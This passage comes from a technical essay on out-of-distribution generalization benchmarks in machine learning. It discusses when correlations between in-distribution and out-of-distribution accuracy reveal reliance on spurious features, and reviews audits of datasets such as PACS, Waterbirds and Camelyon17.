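On a well-specified split, the left side is negative, so ε must be larger than *m*Δ/2. In the example, Δ is 0.414, so with a slope of 1 at least one of the two predictors must miss the line by more than 0.207. Near 84% accuracy, that is about five percentage points, whereas Miller and colleagues conjecture a miss of one point for ERM on some shifts.

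A well-specified split can still produce a tight rising line if Δ is small. The spurious features then add little ID accuracy, so the test has little reliance to detect. Otherwise, a tight line that covers both predictors is strong evidence that the split is misspecified.

The abstract of Salaudeen's MIT *Autonomy Tea Talk* calls the conditions "sufficient—and in some cases necessary". Where they are only sufficient, a split that fails them might still penalise reliance on spurious features. This can't happen in the two-feature example, because the break-even value exactly separates the splits that penalise such reliance from those that don't.

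### A perfect line on a well-specified split

The indirect test works only if the plot includes a predictor that relies only, or almost only, on core features. But a researcher auditing a benchmark can plot only existing models, and those might all rely on the spurious feature to the same degree.

Suppose the data also contain features unrelated to the label, and let every model give equal weight to the core and spurious features. The models differ only in the total weight *t* that they put on the irrelevant features, which acts as a single noise feature. Their accuracies are

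$$z_{\text{ID}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2+t^2}}, \qquad z_{\text{OOD}} = \frac{1+r}{\sqrt{2+t^2}} = \frac{1+r}{2}\,z_{\text{ID}}$$

At *r* = 0 all the models lie exactly on a line with slope one half, but the split is well-specified. The core-only predictor would get 84.1% at both hospitals, whereas a model on the line with the same ID accuracy would get only 69.1% OOD. The plot doesn't include the core-only predictor, so the researcher sees a perfect correlation and wrongly concludes that the split is misspecified.

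Such a collection of models can arise from varying only the amount of training data, one of the things Miller and colleagues varied. A simple way to train a linear classifier is to set each feature's weight to the average of label times feature over the training examples. An irrelevant feature then gets a random weight with variance 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. With 1,000 irrelevant features, *t*² is about 1,000/*n*. The models below differ only in *n*, and the figures ignore the small errors in the weights on the two useful features.

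| Training examples | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy at *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| 1,000 | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| 250 | 79.3% | 65.8% |
| 62 | 68.1% | 59.3% |

More data improves every model at both hospitals because it removes noise from the weights, but it does not reduce the models' reliance on the spurious feature.

In the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, a shift directed against a classifier's weights pushes the classifier off the line. Here it doesn't, because the shift reduces each model's probit accuracy in proportion to the share of the model's weight on the spurious feature, and among these models that share is proportional to ID probit accuracy. The shift therefore lowers the slope of the line without adding scatter.

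The low slope is not enough to identify the problem, because a harmless kind of shift can produce the same slope. Suppose the new hospital's spurious feature keeps its full relation to the label, but the hospital's scanner doubles the noise in every feature. This halves every probit accuracy, so each model in the table has the same OOD accuracy as under the earlier shift, and the plot is identical. However, the core-only predictor now gets 69.1%, well below the 76.0% of the best all-feature model, so the split is misspecified. No analysis of those models' ID and OOD accuracies could distinguish the two shifts.

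How much one can learn from a correlation therefore depends on the model population, the set of trained models used to compute it. The next table gives the correlation between ID and OOD probit accuracy in the two-feature example for three populations. One contains every ratio and sign of the two weights, spread evenly over all directions. Another runs from the core-only predictor to equal weights in even steps of angle. The last has equal weights and varying amounts of noise.

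| *r* | Every direction | Core-only to equal weights | Equal weights plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (misspecified) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.414 (break-even) | 0.92 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 0 (well-specified) | 0.71 | −0.89 | 1 |
| −0.5 (well-specified) | 0.32 | −0.95 | 1 |

On the same split, with *r* = 0, the correlation can be −0.89, 0.71 or 1, depending on the population of models. The population that runs from core-only to equal weights is the most informative, because its models differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature, which is what the test is about. The population that includes every direction is less informative, because half of its rules do worse than chance ID and stretch the plot along its rising diagonal. In that population, a correlation just under 0.92 is possible even on a well-specified split, so an audit's verdict would also depend on the threshold used for a "strong"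 correlation.

Sanyal and colleagues found the same dependence when proving that accuracy on the line can fail. They point out that their assumptions about the data are realistic enough that experiments that did find a line probably already satisfied them, so their proof also needs conditions on the classifier's learned weights.

A weak correlation doesn't prove that a split is well specified either. Adding isotropic noise to CIFAR-10 images produced a weak correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, even though the noise doesn't change how a spurious feature relates to the label. Salaudeen and colleagues report in their paper on aggregation that pooling different kinds of test examples can create the opposite problem, a positive correlation that doesn't hold for some of the examples.

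A line therefore shows that a split is misspecified only if the audited models differ enough in how much they rely on spurious features. Models trained by ERM on the same data may well not. Adding a few models that can't use the suspected feature would make an audit far more convincing. In the example, one core-only model is enough to distinguish the two shifts. On Colored MNIST, a network trained on greyscale images is such a model, but few real datasets have a spurious feature this easy to remove.

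### A test that no method can pass

The definition guarantees that some predictor does better on the test than the all-feature one, but not that anyone can find it from the training data. In the two-feature example, swapping the core and spurious features would leave the distribution of the training hospital's data unchanged, so a method can pick out the core feature only by luck or with outside information about which feature to trust. Even at *r* = −1, where the split is about as well-specified as possible, a method without that information can't do reliably better than chance on the test.

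*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when training on data from several domains solves this problem. In its model, the inputs have *d* dimensions, and *k* of these form the core part, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. The relation between the core part and the remaining *d* − *k* dimensions differs between at least two domains. The task is to find the core part, which can be any *k*-dimensional subspace of the input space, not just a subset of the input variables.

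Their statistical results depend on how diverse the training domains are. Much of the theory uses a linear version in which each spurious feature equals the label times a strength, plus noise, and the strength can change between domains. If none of the strengths change between training domains, no amount of data identifies the core part. They also prove that, in this linear version, the data identify the core part if the differences between domains cover every spurious direction, except in rare cases where effects cancel exactly.

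That condition requires many domains. Covering *d* − *k* directions takes at least *d* − *k* + 1 domains, so ten spurious directions need eleven. When DomainBed holds out one domain of PACS, the three left for training can cover only two directions. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer domains may still be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure. But methods that compare only a few domains could fail to find a core predictor for this reason, even on a well-specified split.

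When the domains do differ, the amount of data matters. Let γ measure how far the spurious features' average values, given the core part, differ between training domains. Under further regularity assumptions, including that the domains differ sufficiently in every spurious direction, the critical number of examples per domain is proportional to

$$n^* \propto \frac{k\,(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

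where |ℰ| is the number of domains. Well below this number, every method has a substantial error in the worst case, and well above it the error of the best method shrinks steadily. Halving γ quadruples the data needed. Doubling the number of domains only halves the examples needed from each, leaving the total unchanged. A few domains that differ a lot can thus be worth more than many similar ones.

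Experiments on artificial data fit this. The usual set-up had four domains and 20 features, four of them core. As γ rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of core features among those selected rose from 20% to 100%. Random selection would also average 20%, so the method learned essentially nothing at γ = 0.1. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%.

#### When the search itself is too hard

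For the paper's main theorem, Zhou and colleagues construct cases where there is enough data to identify the core part, but no algorithm can find it in polynomial time. This means a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The construction starts from a prediction problem in which the inputs predict the label only through one hidden combination of a few of them. It then adds a single spurious feature, equal to the label times a strength that differs between domains, plus noise. Two domains are enough. An exhaustive search can score every candidate direction by how well it predicts, minus a penalty for any change in its covariance with the label between domains. The hidden combination scores highest, and the search needs only a moderate amount of data to find it, but the number of candidates grows exponentially. A fast algorithm that came close to the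 right answer would also solve the original prediction problem, which Zhou and colleagues assume is hard.

Zhou and colleagues don't prove that assumption. It is plausible because of the planted clique problem, the task of finding a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Many researchers believe that no fast method exists for this problem, but Zhou and colleagues say they don't claim that their assumption follows directly from known results about it. They also show that a simple version of the prediction problem can be easy, because with enough data the covariance of each input with the label reveals the hidden combination.

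The theorem also may not really be about spurious correlations. The added spurious feature is a single known input whose covariance with the label visibly changes between domains, so a fast algorithm could discard it. The algorithm would still have to find the hidden combination, which would be just as hard without the spurious feature. The theorem shows that a core predictor can exist and be too hard to find, but it doesn't show that the difficulty comes from separating core features from spurious ones.

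This still affects how benchmark results should be interpreted. If the added feature in such a problem reverses in the test domain, the split is well-specified, because a predictor that uses only the core features exists and would beat the one that uses all features. Yet every practical method would fail to find it. So when all methods score badly on a benchmark, the methods may be poor, the training domains may be too similar or too few, or the core relation may be too hard to learn. Knowing that the split is well-specified isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

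Zhou and colleagues stress that their hard cases are worst-case constructions, not claims about typical benchmarks. They list several kinds of structure that make the task tractable. For example, if the spurious features' correlations with the label vary visibly between domains while the core features' correlations stay the same, a method can screen features one at a time. They think Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits roughly fit this description, but the subtler, higher-dimensional shifts in DomainBed may not.

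Their evidence from image data is less clear than the theory. On Waterbirds and the portraits, they made the "high diversity" condition by reducing the shared spurious bias from 0.9 to zero, which also makes a model less likely to learn the spurious feature. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 68% to 84%, a larger gain than IRM's or group DRO's, as expected if the main change was a weaker bias. On their version of Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM by seven points in worst-group accuracy even when the training domains had the same colour relation. Comparing identical domains can't reveal which feature is spurious, so something else about IRM's training must have produced that lead.

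A more useful comparison is between IRM, ERM and a network trained on greyscale images, which can't use colour. With 500 training images, the greyscale network got 82% OOD accuracy, IRM 72% and ERM 69%. With 2,000 images, the figures were 93%, 91% and 90%. So at 500 images, a predictor that used only core features was ten points better than the one IRM found, and with 2,000 images the gap shrank to two points. The standard Colored MNIST has a ceiling of 75%, so this version must have fewer wrong labels, and its scores aren't comparable with DomainBed's.

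## Which popular benchmarks pass the test

Salaudeen and colleagues audited widely used benchmarks and found that most fail, because they show a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. By their theory, a well-specified split, where using every feature does worse OOD than using core features alone, shouldn't show this correlation. They advise researchers to prioritise benchmarks that don't. Stanford HAI reports that the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and that many of the image datasets were misspecified.

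### Correlations on individual splits

In the later paper on aggregation, Salaudeen and a partly different team measured the correlation again on several standard splits. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The image models ranged from VGG, an older convolutional network, to vision transformers, and the text models from BERT to GPT-2. They also varied the hyperparameters, and started some image models from pretrained weights and others from scratch. All the models for a given split had the same training data.

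The team converted each model's ID and OOD accuracy to the probit scale and computed the Pearson correlation *R* between them across models. Unlike R², *R* is negative when the line slopes downward. They required enough models that adding one more would change *R* by less than 1%. This took 1,010 models for VLCS (photographs from four older datasets) and 610 for Camelyon17 (lymph-node images). They counted *R* above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, *R* below −0.3 as accuracy on the inverse line, and anything in between as weak.

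| Dataset | Test domain | Test examples | Models | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Sketches | 3,929 | 2,804 | 0.81 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location L46 | 6,122 | 2,980 | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays (any finding or none) | The MIMIC-CXR collection | 71,433 | 1,800 | 0.86 |
| VLCS | Photographs from LabelMe | 2,656 | 4,200 | Above 0.3 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 944 | Above 0.3 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 944 | Above 0.3 |
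| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Comments with a shift in demographic identities | 52,823 | 710 | Above 0.3 |

All seven splits are on the line by this standard, but it is loose. An *R* of 0.3 leaves 91% of the variation in OOD accuracy unexplained. Even PACS, at 0.81, has an *R*² of 0.66, compared with 0.996 for ImageNet-V2. In the two-feature example, where the models covered every combination of weights, a well-specified split could have a correlation of almost 0.92. Real models don't cover every combination, so the comparison is rough, but a correlation of 0.81 doesn't by itself prove that a split is misspecified.

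Camelyon17 shows how much the cutoff matters. Miller and colleagues treated it as the clearest exception to accuracy on the line, with an R² of 0.40. If the trend is rising, *R* is about 0.63, which the 0.3 cutoff would count as on the line. The test data probably also come from a different split of the dataset, since Miller and colleagues tested on 85,054 image patches from one hospital and neither hospital in the table supplied that number.

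This later study didn't include FMoW, the satellite image dataset in WILDS. Miller and colleagues found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on FMoW fall very close to a line (R² = 0.984), so it fails the audit's criterion more clearly than any split in the table.

### Why a change of style differs from a change of background

PACS contains 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model trained on all but the sketches might learn that giraffes are yellowish. The sketches are black and white, so this cue can't help the model classify them, but it won't necessarily mislead it either.

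In the two-feature example, the best ID predictor gives equal weight to a core feature and a spurious one. If the spurious feature is always 0 in the new domain, it doesn't affect the score, and the predictor gets 84.1%, the same as the core-only predictor. If it is always 1, its average for positive examples in training, the predictor classifies 97.7% of positives and 50% of negatives correctly, or 73.9% overall. So relying on a missing cue lowers accuracy only if the cue's absence shifts the model's score toward one class.

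This may explain why in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are positively correlated on PACS, even though sketches are hard for models trained on the other styles. ERM scores lower on sketches than on photographs, but that doesn't by itself indicate that a model using only shape would have done better.

Terra Incognita is similar. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* lists it as having 24,788 photographs in ten categories. If one camera mostly catches bobcats beside a particular rock, a model may learn to associate the rock with bobcats. The rock is absent at a new location, so the association would cause systematic errors only if the new background resembled the old one but had different animals in front of it. That can happen, but the dataset's design doesn't ensure it.

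Waterbirds, by contrast, tests models on new combinations of familiar birds and backgrounds. The training set contains many land backgrounds, nearly all with landbirds, so when a waterbird appears on land, the background is strong evidence for the wrong answer. Spawrious applies the same idea to artificially generated pictures of dogs. One version pairs each breed with a background in training, another pairs groups of breeds with groups of backgrounds, and the test images change those pairings. Models that learn to rely on the background can therefore lose accuracy on these tests.

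Colored MNIST has the most extreme shift, because the correlation between colour and label reverses in one of its three domains. But only the split that tests on that domain is well-specified, which follows from how often colour and label agree in each domain.

| Agreement in the test domain | Average agreement in training | Best ID predictor uses | Its OOD accuracy | Core-only OOD accuracy | Split |
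|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | Shape | 75% | 75% | Misspecified |
| 80% | 50% | Shape | 75% | 75% | Misspecified |
| 10% | 85% | Colour | 10% | 75% | Well-specified |

DomainBed averages all three Colored MNIST splits, so two thirds of a method's score comes from splits that can't show whether ordinary training would have relied on colour.

Covid-19 X-ray benchmarks could be well-specified or misspecified. Suppose the positive training images come from one hospital and the negative ones from another. A model can learn to recognise the hospital, for example from the lettering on its images. If the test images pair that lettering with the opposite diagnosis, the split is likely to be well-specified. If they come from a third hospital with unfamiliar lettering, the effect depends on which class the model happens to associate with the new lettering. The 0.86 for chest X-rays above doesn't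 show whether a Covid-19 split would be well-specified, because that task was to detect any abnormal finding, and the training images came from four other collections.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

A dataset can also change verdict without any change to its images. Suppose a spurious feature misleads the model on a share *q* of the test examples. The all-feature predictor has accuracy *h* where the feature helps and *l* where it misleads, while the core-only predictor has accuracy *c* on both groups. By average accuracy, the split is well-specified when

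$$(1-q)\,h + q\,l < c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{h-c}{h-l}$$

With *h* = 98%, *l* = 60% and *c* = 90%, misleading examples have to make up more than 21% of the test set. When models are compared by worst-group accuracy, only *l* and *c* matter.

| Misleading examples | All-feature, average | Core-only, average | All-feature, worst group | Core-only, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
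| 10% | 94.2% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 90% | 60% | 90% |

The split in the first row is misspecified when measured by average accuracy but well-specified when measured by worst-group accuracy. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy would also depend on the metric. As models relied more on the spurious feature, their ID accuracy and average OOD accuracy would rise while their worst-group accuracy fell.

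Average accuracy can hide the problem, as it does on the Waterbirds benchmark. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images. On a test set with that mix, group DRO's gain of nearly 25 points over ERM on these images would add only 0.3 points to the average. Group DRO's reported average was 0.7 points lower than ERM's, so the two methods rank in opposite orders on average accuracy and on accuracy for waterbirds on land.

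On the text dataset CivilComments, accuracy across the whole OOD set rises with ID accuracy, which would make the benchmark misspecified. Stanford HAI reports that the audit team found spurious correlations to be a concern in this dataset too. Both findings can hold because a model can improve on most comments while doing badly on comments that mention a particular identity. Group DRO's lead over ERM on this dataset was in worst-group accuracy.

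However, worst-group accuracy can still follow the line. The tight line for FMoW was for accuracy in the worst world region. A region can be hard because it has less training data or unfamiliar buildings, even when no learned cue points to the wrong answer. Worst-group accuracy tests reliance on a spurious feature only if the groups isolate the cases where that feature is misleading.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

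*OoD-Bench* (2021) sorts benchmarks without using the line, by separating two kinds of shift. As *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) defines them, a diversity shift occurs when the test data come from a part of the input space that training didn't cover, while the data-generating process stays the same. A correlation shift occurs when spurious correlations in the training data change or reverse in the test data.

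These categories fit the audit's reasoning in the clear cases. Sketches and new camera locations mainly introduce features that were absent from the training data, which is diversity shift. Waterbirds and Spawrious change which familiar features appear together, which is correlation shift.

But the kind of shift doesn't determine whether a split is well-specified. When a spurious feature's correlation with the label merely weakens, that is a correlation shift, but the feature can still be worth using, as in the two-feature example. Under a diversity shift, using a spurious feature can hurt accuracy. Suppose the spurious feature is image brightness, which averages 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones in training, and a new scanner gives every image a brightness of 4, a value that almost never occurs in training. Because the all-feature predictor relies on brightness, it now classifies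 nearly everyone as sick and gets about 50%, while the core-only predictor keeps its 84.1%.

In the *OoD-Bench* experiments, most existing datasets were each dominated by one of two kinds of shift, and most methods didn't do equally well on both groups of datasets. A method's leaderboard average therefore depends on how many datasets of each kind the suite includes. A method that helps only under correlation shift would look unremarkable on a suite made up mostly of new styles and locations, even if it worked as intended. Stanford HAI reports a similar warning from the audit team about averaging results across datasets.

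### Covariate shift and concept shift

*NICO++* (2023) instead measures covariate shift, a change in the inputs with no change in how the label depends on the whole input, and concept shift, a change in that dependence. It compares datasets including PACS, VLCS, iWildCam and FMoW with a new benchmark, which has 200,000 images according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*. The new benchmark has the highest covariate shift and the lowest concept shift of the datasets compared, which the paper presents as evidence that it is better for evaluation.

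This is consistent with the audit, which favours tests where a relation to the label changes, because the two approaches concern different relations. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label whatever is behind it, so the correct label for a given image never changes. The shift changes how well the background alone predicts the label. An ideal version of the dataset could therefore be well-specified without any concept shift.

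A high rank on the *NICO++* measures isn't evidence that a benchmark would pass or fail the audit, because neither low concept shift nor high covariate shift shows whether relying on spurious features lowers test accuracy. A large change of drawing style, for example, may leave every learned cue either useful or harmless. Low concept shift is still a sensible requirement, because otherwise the same picture could have different correct answers in training and testing, and a method couldn't learn the new answer from the training data.

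### Do benchmarks with spurious features agree?

Most splits in DomainBed and WILDS don't penalise reliance on spurious features. Researchers have built other benchmarks to contain such features, but Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that these disagree substantially with one another. The best methods on one benchmark can perform poorly on another. The team set out three requirements that a benchmark should satisfy to evaluate methods meaningfully, and concluded that some benchmarks don't do this and that several of the methods aren't robust enough for widespread use.

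This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to replace the current leaderboards with a list of well-specified splits. The definition compares two ideal predictors on one split, so it doesn't guarantee that a method that comes close to the core-only predictor on one dataset will do so on another. The spurious feature may be easy to learn in one dataset and hard in another, as Qiao and Low suggested for gender in the celebrity portraits. Access to group labels can also affect a ranking, as it probably did on Waterbirds.

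Bell and colleagues recommend that practitioners choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. That seems better than trusting an average across benchmarks, but practitioners have to know what kind of spurious correlation to expect before they can judge which benchmark is similar.

### What a weak correlation can mean

Measurement noise alone can produce a low correlation, even on a misspecified split. If each model's measured OOD accuracy is its true accuracy plus an independent error, the observed correlation is approximately

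$$R_{\text{observed}} \approx R_{\text{true}}\cdot\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of true OOD accuracy across models and *e* is the standard deviation of the error.

Take models with OOD accuracies around 80% that truly differ by a standard deviation of one point, and a true correlation of 0.9. With 10,000 independent test images, *e* is 0.4 points and the observed correlation is about 0.84. With 100 images, *e* is 4 points and the observed correlation falls to about 0.22, which is weak by the 0.3 cutoff. The shift itself is the same in both cases. (Real models see the same test images and share many mistakes, so their errors aren't fully independent and the fall would usually be smaller.)

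A large test set can still be imprecise if its examples come from only a few slides, as in Miller and colleagues' Camelyon17 test, which uses ten. Training more models would reduce the uncertainty about *R* for that particular test set, but not the imprecision from having so few slides. A clearly negative correlation is harder to attribute to independent noise, because such noise pulls *R* towards zero rather than reversing a rising trend.

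Salaudeen and colleagues found a related effect in real data, where the correlation was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong. Examples that are merely hard or mislabelled can therefore produce both low accuracy and a weak correlation, so neither one identifies a spurious feature.

A misspecified split can still be a sound test of something else. The sketches in PACS test whether a model recognises a giraffe from its outline, and location L46 in Terra Incognita tests whether it can find an animal in an unfamiliar place. An ecologist about to install new cameras needs to know whether a model can find animals in new places, so its accuracy at L46 is useful evidence even with a correlation of 0.89.

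## How the choice of models and the pooling of examples can hide a reversal

The correlation of 0.89 at location L46 depends on which models the researchers trained and on their decision to score every model on all 6,122 photographs together. With other models, or with only some of the photographs, models with higher ID accuracy can have lower OOD accuracy.

In the equal-weights example, models that all depend equally on a spurious feature can lie on a perfect rising line, so the choice of models can matter in theory. Damien Teney and three co-authors argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that this choice has also hidden falling trends in real data. They start from four patterns in an earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues, who fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet and tested them on many pairs of domains.

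| Pattern | Example (training → test) | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | DomainNet, clip art → sketches | Gains in ID accuracy carry over |
| Vertical line | PACS, sketches → photographs | Models equally good ID differ widely OOD |
| Low horizontal line | DomainNet, infographics → quick drawings | No model copes with the shift |
| No clear trend | Terra Incognita, location 46 → location 38 | Both accuracies vary, without a pattern |

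In the audit, PACS and Terra Incognita both showed rising trends, but the test domains were sketches for PACS and location 46 for Terra Incognita. The set of models also differed, so we can't tell whether the test domains or the models made the difference.

Wenzel and colleagues reported no falling line. Teney and colleagues add it as a fifth pattern and call its cause "misspecification", meaning that ERM favours features that reduce accuracy on the OOD test. Salaudeen and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite situation. A split with a steep falling line has a misspecified training objective in Teney's sense, but would usually count as a well-specified benchmark in Salaudeen's.

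### A more varied set of models

Most of the evidence comes from Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph-node images. Teney and colleagues took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. For each network, they retrained only the last layer, a linear classifier, from scratch with ten seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ERM models.

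To cover a wider range, they also trained classifiers in batches of 24 with an extra penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here *h* is the set of features the frozen network extracts from image *x*, and *g*ᵢ(*h*) is classifier *i*'s highest class score. The gradient ∇ measures how sensitive that score is to each feature in *h*. If two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way, the dot product of their gradients is large, so the penalty pushes the 24 classifiers to use different features. This method produced another 24,000 models.

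Among ERM models built on the same pretrained network but trained for different numbers of passes, those with higher ID accuracy usually had lower OOD accuracy. The effect was so small that, for the hospital reserved for OOD validation, the team needed close-up plots about two percentage points wide and two points high to show it.

The penalised classifiers spread over a much wider area, on plots that run from 70% to 100% ID accuracy. Their OOD accuracy first rises with ID accuracy and then falls. This pattern is clearer for some of the ten networks than for others, and the team shows it in plots without giving correlation coefficients.

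Nobody would normally deploy these classifiers, and Teney and colleagues chose the penalty strength because it gave a wide spread of ID accuracies. The classifiers do show that a falling trend can exist, since training on the same features could have produced any of them. They are much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary comparison of models would find such a trend. The trade-off also isn't a fixed property of Camelyon17. Teney and colleagues point out that the best methods on the public leaderboard, which use extra knowledge about the task, beat every model in their study on both ID and OOD accuracy.

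### How the falling trend disappeared

To show how a study could miss the trend, the team replotted only the ERM models trained for ten passes, with all ten pretrained networks on one plot. The points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found. ID accuracy was almost the same for every model, but OOD accuracy varied widely.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that, within each pretrained network, OOD accuracy falls by exactly two points for every point that ID accuracy rises, so the correlation is −1. ID accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points within each network, and the networks' average OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points. If all networks have the same average ID accuracy, the correlation over the pooled models is only −0.07. If the networks' average ID accuracies instead have a standard deviation of 0.3 points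 and a correlation of 0.5 with their average OOD accuracies, the pooled correlation is +0.30, which is about the audit's cutoff for accuracy on the line.

The pooled correlation and the correlation within a network are both valid. The first is relevant to someone choosing among pretrained networks, and the second to someone who has chosen one and is deciding how long to train it.

Studies of Camelyon17 have reported very different relations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues found a loose relation, while Salaudeen and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 at hospital 4 and 0.80 at hospital 5. Some of this variation comes from differences in the studies' test data. But the rank correlation at hospital 5 is 0.48, so a group of very weak models may account for much of the 0.80 correlation there.

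Earlier studies tried to get variety by using many architectures. Teney and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because different architectures often learn similar features and fail in similar ways. They also object to choosing models by ID accuracy and then drawing conclusions about how ID and OOD accuracy are related. Their example is the paper that introduced Spawrious, the artificial dog pictures. Its creators tuned every method for ID accuracy and got 98% to 99% from all of them. They reported no correlation, but ID accuracy varied so little that they could hardly have found one.

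The same problem affects DomainBed's training-domain validation, which keeps only the network with the highest ID accuracy from each search. If OOD accuracy peaks before ID accuracy, this rule discards the best OOD model, and readers can't tell from the published scores that it existed.

### Five more datasets

The first version of the study covered only Camelyon17. After reviewers asked about this, the team added five datasets. Three of them come from WildTime, a suite that separates training and test data by date. In the reviewers' FAQ attached to the paper, the team says it chose the five without knowing what pattern they would show. It trained standard networks with ordinary methods, including ERM and rebalancing of classes or groups, and recorded both accuracies after every pass through the data.

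| Dataset | OOD measure | Relation between ID and OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific preprints, 172 categories | Average accuracy, other years | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Falling |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Trade-off after fine-tuning, almost none when only the last layer is trained |
| Yearbook portraits | Average and worst-period accuracy, other years | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the top |
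| Hospital readmissions | AUC, other years | Mostly rising |

Teney and colleagues count this as inverse patterns on four of the five. The portraits are the weakest case, because the relation there is mostly positive and the trade-off appears only among the best models. They reply, fairly, that the best models are the ones researchers compare, but a small decline at the top of a mostly rising trend is still weaker evidence than a decline across all the models.

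Waterbirds shows the largest effect. On one plot, ID accuracy ranges from about 87% to 97% and worst-group accuracy from about 52% to 88%. This is expected, because Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset so that backgrounds would mislead a model on its worst group. The preprint abstracts are more interesting because they are real texts with a natural shift over time, and the trade-off appears both within each training method and between methods.

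Measurement noise could also explain part of the evidence for a trade-off. The plots mark the pass with the best ID accuracy and the pass with the best OOD accuracy in each training run, and the two often differ. But if ten passes were equally good and differed only by noise, the pass with the best ID accuracy would still differ from the one with the best OOD accuracy nine times out of ten. So a difference between them doesn't establish a trade-off. The consistent trends across methods on the abstracts are harder to explain by noise.

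Teney and colleagues also found falling trends in other researchers' results, often trends that those researchers hadn't emphasised. They mention three tests of natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), where a model can exploit shortcuts in the training data. They also cite Naganuma and colleagues, who searched a wider range of hyperparameters than usual on OOD benchmarks and found other patterns besides the straight line.

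### Did anyone say the line was universal?

Miller and colleagues never claimed a rising line for every dataset, and they reported exceptions, including Camelyon17. Teney and colleagues accept that the experiments in such papers show only that the correlation is surprisingly strong on many benchmarks. They object to the advice these papers draw from it, quoting Miller and colleagues' suggestion that, with such a correlation, "we can focus on a single metric", and Wenzel and colleagues' advice that "the main focus should be to improve the ID classification error".

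The second quotation supports the complaint better, because Wenzel and colleagues were advising practitioners in general. Miller and colleagues were describing a possible consequence of a correlation between the two accuracies, so their statement allows for datasets where the accuracies aren't correlated.

Another argument in the reply doesn't depend on what anyone claimed. If researchers assume that OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy and keep only the models with the best ID accuracy, they can no longer find out whether the assumption was true. A few datasets are enough to show that exceptions exist, as Teney's team argues, but someone who wants to assume the line on a new dataset needs evidence about that dataset. The team says it's difficult to estimate how common the exceptions are.

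### Searching for the examples that reverse the trend

One of the earlier cases that Teney and colleagues list concerns the choice of examples. Kaplun and colleagues found a set of CIFAR images, CIFAR-10-Neg, on which image classifiers do worse as their ID accuracy improves. In their paper on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues search systematically for such sets with a method called OODSelect.

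The method starts with a table **Z** that has one row for each model and one column for each OOD example. An entry is 1 if the model classified the example correctly and 0 if it didn't. Here is an invented case with three models and ten examples, summarised by the number of correct answers.

| Model | ID accuracy | Right on examples 1–6 | Right on examples 7–10 | OOD accuracy, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
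| A | 70% | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 50% |
| B | 80% | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 60% |
| C | 90% | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 70% |

OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy over all ten examples, but on the last four it falls from 75% to 50% to 25%. Pooling hides the fall because the rise on the other six is larger.

With real data nobody knows in advance which columns to pick. OODSelect describes a choice of examples by a list **s** of zeros and ones, one for each example, and fixes the number of examples at *S*. Each model's accuracy on the chosen examples is then **Zs**/*S*. The aim is to make the correlation with ID accuracy, both on the probit scale, as low as possible:

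$$\min_{\mathbf{s}\in\{0,1\}^d}\ \mathrm{corr}\!\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\ \mathrm{acc}^{\mathbf{s}}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j} s_j = S$$

There are far too many subsets to try them all. The researchers therefore let each *s*ⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, and replace the fixed size with a penalty for missing it:

$$\min_{\mathbf{s}\in[0,1]^d}\ \mathrm{corr}\!\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\ \mathrm{acc}^{\mathbf{s}}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\right)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

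Now a computer can improve **s** step by step by following the gradient, as in training a neural network, and the values tend to end up close to 0 or 1. The result isn't guaranteed to be the best possible subset. Picking examples one at a time by their immediate benefit wouldn't guarantee that either, because the effect of adding an example depends on which others are already in the set.

A search this flexible could easily fit chance patterns in a particular collection of models, so Salaudeen and colleagues split the models at random. They used 60% to find the subset, 20% to choose between versions of the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations.

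### How large the subsets are

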